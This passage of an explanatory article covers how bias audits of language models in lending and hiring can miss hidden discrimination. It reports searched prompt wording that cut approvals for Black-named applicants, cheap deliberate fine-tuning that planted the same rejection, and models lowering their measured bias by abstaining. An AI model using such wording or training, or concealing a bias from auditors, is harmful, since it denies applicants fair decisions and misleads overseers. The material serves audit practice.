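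These errors differ from gaps between groups. An instruction that raised everyone's score by 2 would produce an error of 2 and no gap. The first three instructions mostly narrowed the gaps, though both models still favoured Black people under all of them. With the redacted version added, the researchers could no longer detect any average effect of race or gender, so an audit that only compared groups would have passed both models. Yet compared with no instruction, the errors were nearly twice as large for GPT-4.1 and nearly three times as large for Qwen.

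A large error does not always change a decision. If a response rises from 2 to 5.85, the probability of "yes" rises from 88% to 99.7%, and the person gets the loan both times. A fall of the same size from 1 lowers the probability from 73% to 5%, reversing the decision. Part of the error may come from the wording of the instructions, since the blind baseline did not include them. Adding "ignore race and gender" to the redacted scenarios would show how much of the error the wording causes.

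Consulting a blinded copy worked better. The researchers gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a copy of itself with no memory of the conversation. When the copy received a properly redacted scenario and the model received its answer, the model usually adopted it. The error fell below the no-instruction level in both models under all three instructions, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

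The models did this less well unaided. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. GPT-4.1 never mentioned the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in a third of them. Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of its calls. The researchers therefore wrote the redactions themselves for the main test.

The blinded copy has the same weights as the original, so it has the same stereotypes but no group to apply them to. Blinding works in scenarios where a stated race and a few pronouns are the only cues, but a real CV may mention Howard University, which can suggest the applicant's race. Christian and Mazor also acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires awareness of a fact, which redaction cannot provide.

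### Removing the stereotype and keeping the knowledge

If a model's stereotypes and its knowledge of who belongs to which group depend on different parts of the model, an engineer could remove the stereotypes and keep the knowledge. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (EACL 2026), Shan and Mueller tried this on Gemma-2 9B by editing its hidden states.

They had the model assign a race or gender to 400 names, which is knowledge it may legitimately need, and to 41 professions, where any strong preference is a stereotype. They then broke the hidden states into features with sparse autoencoders and switched off the 100 most relevant features in each layer. One way of choosing them was by attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the label the model gives. The other was by correlation, which finds features that are active when a particular group is present. They measured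 bias as the distance between the model's labels, $P$, and a reference distribution, $R$:

$$KL(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share.

Switching off features chosen by attribution from the name task reduced bias about race and professions by 34.2%, while accuracy at recognising race from names fell by only 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by only 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%. So a model can lose part of a stereotype and still recognise the group. However, the result for race depended heavily on how the features were chosen. Switching off only the features that both methods had picked could increase racial bias by more than 95%. Even the successful edit made the labels for janitors and carpenters more skewed, though it reduced the skew for engineers and developers.

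Shan and Mueller also asked the model what level of education each profession requires, and compared its answers with American labour statistics. Switching off the attribution features increased the measured bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every job, an effect they call prior collapse. For teachers, for example, it had previously given a range of levels but now gave only that one. Switching off features chosen by correlation reduced the same measure by 30.7%.

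That increase reflects a loss of knowledge more than a growth of prejudice, because the edit removed what the model used to tell professions apart and left it with its most common answer. It is still a warning for anyone who removes features because they seem to carry bias, since these features responded to formal and technical language, not to any mention of a group. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition have independent mechanisms, but they also describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognition. Their figures, which cover one family of models, suggest that the mechanisms are partly independent.

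### A race direction for every prompt

An edit that separates the two in one task may not do so in the next. Nguyen and Tan found the race dimensions in their small Gemma model by looking for a subspace $R$ that behaves like the applicant's race. They took a target applicant $t$ and a source applicant $s$ with a different name, and swapped only the part of the hidden state in that subspace:

$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s)$$

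$P_R$ picks out the part of a hidden state inside the subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ picks out the rest. If $R$ captures race, the model should now decide as it would if the target had the source's name. It did so 85% of the time in the best layer for university admissions.

They then took a subspace learned from admissions and averaged it out in other settings. In hiring, the bias score fell from 7.28 to 2.67 with little change in the acceptance rate. But deleting random dimensions lowered the score to 3.95, so less than a third of the improvement clearly depended on finding the subspace that represents race. The edit failed outright on applications written as bulleted lists.

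When names were the only cue to race, Gemma favoured White applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, it accepted 19% of White applicants and between 57% and 71% of applicants from the other groups. The direction of the bias depended on how the prompt conveyed race, so the model evidently did not apply one racial preference whenever it knew an applicant's race. With race stated, averaging out the race subspace reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire hidden state reduced it to 5.05, so little of the reduction was specific to the subspace.

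### What an engineer should try to remove

The attribute is a poor target for removal in a model with many uses, because medicine, translation and discrimination law all need that information. Llama's implicit answers also improved when the researchers put race back. Where a decision should be blind to the attribute, it is simpler to leave it out of the input, as the blinded copy does, and then look for proxies.

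The stereotype is a better target for removal, because a model has no need to favour "she" when a prompt mentions a nurse and gives no other information about the person. But the model still needs to represent the stereotype. A model that moderates online comments, for example, can't recognise a sneer about women and shopping without the association between them. Representing an assumption that people make is different from applying it, and a probe that detects the association can't easily distinguish the two.

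The most defensible target is the path from the attribute or the stereotype to the decision. In the toy hiring model, $s = q + 0.4g$, that path is the weight of 0.4 on $g$. If that weight is set to zero, the model can still use $g$ to choose the right pronoun in a letter. Karvonen and Marks judged their affine edit in hiring by much the same standard.

Even so, not every such path is unfair. The employer in Dwork and colleagues' example has to use a candidate's community to interpret a degree. A rule for hiring that allows this is

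$$P(\text{yes} \mid q, g) = P(\text{yes} \mid q)$$

The model may use a person's group to estimate their merit, $q$, but two people of equal merit must have the same chance whatever their group. An employer who believed that one group was less committed could build that belief into $q$ and still satisfy the equation, so the reasons for using group information have to be open to challenge.

An anti-bias instruction conceals a bias only if an unfair path remains and some realistic input can reopen it.

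## What this means for bias audits

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot inspect how a person's group might affect a decision inside the model. The auditor can still try realistic inputs that might bring back that effect after steering, and can work out how large a gap between groups the tests would have missed.

### What a clean result establishes

Gemma's clean result in the mortgage experiment rested on 22 discordant pairs out of 1,500, of which 12 favoured the applicant with the White name and 10 the applicant with the Black name. If $b$ and $c$ are those two counts and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

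$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{2}{1500} \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{22-4/1500}}{1500} \approx 0.31 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.75 points. The audit therefore rules out a gap of several points, but not a gap of half a point, which would mean 500 fewer approvals for every 100,000 applications from people with Black names. Narrowing the interval to a quarter of a point either way would take about 9,000 pairs.

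An audit report should give this interval as well as the result of a significance test. The test here gave a p-value of 0.83, so the data show no sign of a gap. An audit of 150 pairs with one discordant pair in each direction would show even less sign of a gap, yet its interval would run from −1.8 to +1.8 points.

The interval also depends on who the applicants were. The experiment spread them evenly over a wide range of credit scores, so many of the decisions may have been clear-cut. If all 22 discordant pairs came from 300 borderline applications, the gap among those applications would be 0.67 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +3.7. A lender whose customers are mostly borderline could therefore have a much larger gap than the headline figure allows. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, although the experiment used only 15 names for each group. If one name in particular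 affected Gemma's decisions, the true uncertainty would be greater.

The result does not carry over to another prompt at all. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann had a second model write new underwriting instructions for Gemma. It searched for wording that would lower approvals for Black names while keeping approvals for White names steady. Four searches produced these instructions, which the researchers tested on 500 new pairs:

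| Instruction, in outline | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
| Favour applicants whose name and region suggest "social credibility" | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Check that name and location fit the area's established homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Look for "professional pedigree" in career and neighbourhood | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Look harder at any profile that feels unfamiliar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

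None of the instructions mentions race, and Gemma's weights were the same as in the clean audit. The first two tell the model to consider the applicant's name, which a careful lender would never do. The third does not, but it still halved the approval rate for Black names. The fourth reads like ordinary corporate guidance, but its gap comes from a net difference of nine pairs and could be due to chance. A search program was looking for harmful wording, so the table does not show how often a lender would write such a prompt by accident.

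### Testing the product and not the model

An audit should test the configuration used to make decisions: the model version, the system prompt, the document collection, the settings and the rule that turns an answer into a decision. It should also vary the context, because adding ordinary company text produced racial gaps on hiring prompts that had passed a simpler test. Useful variations include other job descriptions, lower acceptance rates and demographic cues other than names.

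The auditor may not know which instructions apply, because each company that adds to the system prompt sees only its own part. Neumann and colleagues point out that if the product is biased, none of these companies can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another company's or the combination. Asking the model for its instructions is unreliable. Microsoft, for example, suggests a system prompt to its Azure OpenAI customers that instructs the model to decline such requests.

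Neumann and colleagues tested how much a hidden line can matter, using six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They told each model that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or trade union members, and had it describe all 50. The information about the user appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. For each group described, they measured how far the negativity of the description varied with the user's identity:

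$$B_j = \max_i s_{i,j} - \min_i s_{i,j}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the negative sentiment towards group $j$ when the user belongs to group $i$. The average was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models and almost unchanged in GPT-4o-mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists maintain an exploitative status quo. When the user's message gave the same identity, it wrote a neutral description.

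Decisions also changed depending on where the user's race was stated. In a scenario about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did.

The study attributes these differences to the position of the information, but the wording also differed. The system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. The extra instruction could explain much of the effect. Either way, a sentence that the auditor cannot see can change how the model treats people.

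When an auditor can't read the hidden layers of instructions, the best approach is to submit test applications through the live product, by the same route as real ones, so that the instructions affect both in the same way. This measures the combined effect of the instructions but does not show which one caused it or when one changes. The company can watch for changes by running a small fixed set of paired applications every week. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest that the configuration has changed, even if no gap has appeared within the pairs.

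An audit needs to be repeated after any change to the model, a prompt or the document collection. Even a tiny change to the weights can introduce bias. Tripathy and Buckmann trained Gemma to reject applicants with Black names by adding 5,888 adjustable numbers to the model's 12 billion, for less than a dollar. They did this on purpose, so the experiment is weak evidence about bias introduced by accident. Still, an auditor needs proof that the version in use is the one that was audited.

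The auditor should also run the test without the anti-bias instruction. The model will return to its earlier behavior, but most companies don't know what that was. If the gap is 0.2 points with the instruction and 0.3 without it, losing the instruction would do little harm. If the gap rises from 0.2 points to 8, the company's fairness depends on one sentence, and the company should control edits to that sentence as strictly as changes to the model. The auditor should also test weaker versions, such as a shortened instruction or one placed after the CV. The test set needs plenty of borderline applicants, because they are the ones mainly affected when the model only partly follows the instruction.

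### Counting the answers a model withholds

A model can also reduce its measured bias by declining to answer. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models on two sets of questions about social groups. One, BBQ, allows the answer "unknown". The other, UnQover, asks similar questions that the text does not settle, but offers only two people as answers.

For models available both with and without instruction tuning, Jeong and colleagues counted how often the tuned version answered "unknown" to BBQ questions on which the untuned version had picked a person. Two of Google's Gemma models did so on more than half of these questions. On UnQover, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in smaller models. GPT-4o-mini often answered "unknown" on BBQ but chose women more often when it had to choose. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly makes models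 abstain.

BBQ's score for unanswerable questions makes this hard to notice. It is

$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1-\text{accuracy}) \times \left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{all answers except "unknown"}}} - 1\right)$$

and on these questions accuracy is simply the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model picks a person in 80 questions out of 100 and chooses the stereotyped one 64 times. Its accuracy is 0.2, so its score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. After tuning, it picks a person only five times and chooses the stereotyped one four times. The score falls to 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, although the lean among its actual choices is exactly the same.

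More abstention does not always lower the bias score. The smallest Llama model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, abstained much more after tuning, but its average score on unanswerable questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71 on a scale that runs to 100. It had mostly stopped giving answers that went against the stereotype. Tuning can also change which answers a model chooses when it does not abstain. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score on answerable questions fell from 31.37 to 4.78, and abstention does not explain the fall because that score leaves out "unknown" answers.

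Jeong and colleagues also compared the hidden states of five pairs of original and tuned models. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 when two models arrange the same set of prompts in the same pattern. Matching layers scored 0.94 or higher on average, and the researchers infer that tuning suppresses stereotypical associations without removing them. The measure is too coarse to show this because it compares the whole arrangement of hidden states, of which a stereotype may be a very small part. In the mortgage experiment, the average difference between racial groups was about 1% of the size of a hidden state. Tuning could remove a difference that small and barely change the score.

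These results come from training, but prompts can have a similar effect, as when a short anti-bias phrase made Mistral answer "unknown" to nearly everything. A decision system abstains when it declines to decide on an application or refers it to a person, and an audit should count those cases separately for each group. Suppose a lender's model approves 45 of 100 applicants from one group, denies 45 and refers 10. Of 100 applicants from another group, it approves 30, denies 30 and refers 40. Both groups have a 50% approval rate among decided cases, but the second group gets a third fewer immediate approvals.

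### What access to internals adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With the weights, an auditor can search for failures more effectively, examine hidden states and test what further training brings out. They also recommended access to supporting information, such as the model's documentation, data and deployment details. Tripathy and Buckmann make a similar argument about lending and propose adding steering experiments to the usual paired-prompt audit.

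Access to a model's internals can show whether it still uses information such as race when its outputs alone can't settle the question. In the hiring tests, editing the race direction closed most of the gap that remained after an anti-bias instruction, which showed that the models were still using race. Auditors can also use internals to decide what to test next. If a hobby on a CV moves the hidden states along the race direction, the auditor can build pairs of CVs that differ only in that hobby.

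Internal tests can also be wrong. A probe may detect only the name on the application, a test with a small sample may miss a real signal, and an oversized steering vector may force decisions that no applicant's details would produce. An auditor who counted every attribute a probe can detect as bias would fail almost any model that can read a name.

The main objection to relying on internals is that harm comes from decisions, and the law usually judges decisions too. Under Colorado's new AI statute, for instance, a developer or deployer may be liable for unlawful discrimination "arising from a consequential decision" that the technology materially influenced. A rejected applicant has no grounds to sue over an encoded stereotype that never affects a decision.

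This is a good objection to treating a probe result as proof of discrimination. It is a weaker objection to using internals to predict discrimination, since a company wants to know how its system will treat next month's applicants. Even for prediction, access to the deployment is often more useful than access to the internals. Without needing the weights, researchers exposed the hiring gaps with company text and college names, and the bias in bedtime stories with an ordinary request for a story. An auditor with the full prompt, the documents and a log of real inputs could find such failures in a closed model.

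Different parties control the access an audit needs. The company that deploys a product can hand over its own prompt, documents and decision records. Only the developer of a closed model can give auditors access to its hidden states or to the developer's own instructions. The developer can also give partial access by providing the scores behind each answer, which reveal effects too small to change a decision. It can also run an auditor's code on its own machines and return only the statistics, without releasing the weights. If a product stores vectors from the model for search or ranking, the auditor needs to test those separately.

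### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the only one of three prominent laws that requires outcome data. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favourably scores each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate.

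This ratio is less informative than a paired-prompt audit, because real applicants are not matched on qualifications. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, equal selection rates may mean that the tool scores women lower than equally qualified men. A yearly audit can also go out of date as soon as somebody edits the prompt. Enforcement has been weak. State auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

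The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty is part of the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data, and it does not prescribe an outcome statistic or a test of the model's internals. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment delayed the rules for AI used in employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

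The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is uncertain whether a rewritten system prompt would count as a significant design change.

Several provisions deal with access. Under strict safeguards, companies may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias if synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one can obtain documentation and technical access for testing from the original provider, unless that provider has clearly ruled out that change. The provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the technical access it needs.

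The EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and can appoint independent auditors. The wording is broad enough to cover hidden states, though it does not mention them. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally oversee a recruitment product that a separate firm builds on a closed model.

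Colorado requires neither outcome data nor internal evidence. Its original AI law would have imposed a duty of care and annual impact assessments, but the state dropped both before they took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires companies to tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. People can ask for human review of an adverse decision, so far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, but the developer does not have to disclose model weights.

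Two provisions of Colorado's new AI law would still help an auditor. Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to materially affect a system's outputs, including changes to model parameters and default settings. Deployers must keep compliance records for three years, and the law lists documentation of "material mitigation changes" as an example. Removing an anti-bias instruction would seem to fit that description. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May.

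| Law | Start date | Outcome data | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Required every year | Not required |
| EU AI Act, employment and credit | 2 December 2027 | No set statistic, but providers must look for bias | Not required, though the AI Office can order access to some systems |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Not required | Not required |

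### A staged audit

Few auditors will get every kind of access, so it makes sense to start with the tests that need the least access. Each stage of testing supports a limited claim.

1. Record the configuration. List the model version, visible prompts, documents, settings and decision rule, and note which layers are hidden. If some are, the auditor can make claims only about the product as it behaved on the test dates.

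2. Run matched pairs through the live product. Before starting, choose the largest gap that would be acceptable, and include many borderline cases. Report the gap, its interval, the number of discordant pairs and the abstentions for each group. If the whole interval lies within the limit, the auditor can say that any average gap is probably smaller than the limit for this configuration and these applicants. The mortgage result would pass with a limit of one point but would be inconclusive with a limit of half a point.

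3. Change the context. Use other job descriptions, documents and acceptance rates, and replace names with less obvious cues. If the gaps stay within the limit, the claim extends to the range of conditions tested. If one does not, the auditor can name the condition under which the product treats groups differently. Twenty variations tested at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm even in a fair system, so any alarm needs a second test on new pairs.

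4. Remove the anti-bias instruction, then try weakened versions. If a gap opens, the auditor can say that equal treatment depends on the instruction. If none opens, the product did not need the instruction in these tests. Neither result shows what the hidden states contain while the instruction is in place.

5. Examine the internals, if the developer allows it. With the instruction in place, delete the group direction and compare the effect with that of deleting random directions. If only the group direction changes the gap, the auditor can say that the model was using group information, even if the original outputs were equal. If nothing changes, the auditor can say that the test found no use of that direction for this decision. A claim that the instruction had stopped the model from using it would also require evidence that the same deletion closes a gap when the instruction is absent.

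6. Monitor real decisions and repeat the earlier stages after every material change. Differences between real groups of applicants are a reason to investigate, not proof of bias, because the applicants are not matched. Once the configuration changes, the old audit supports claims only about the old configuration.
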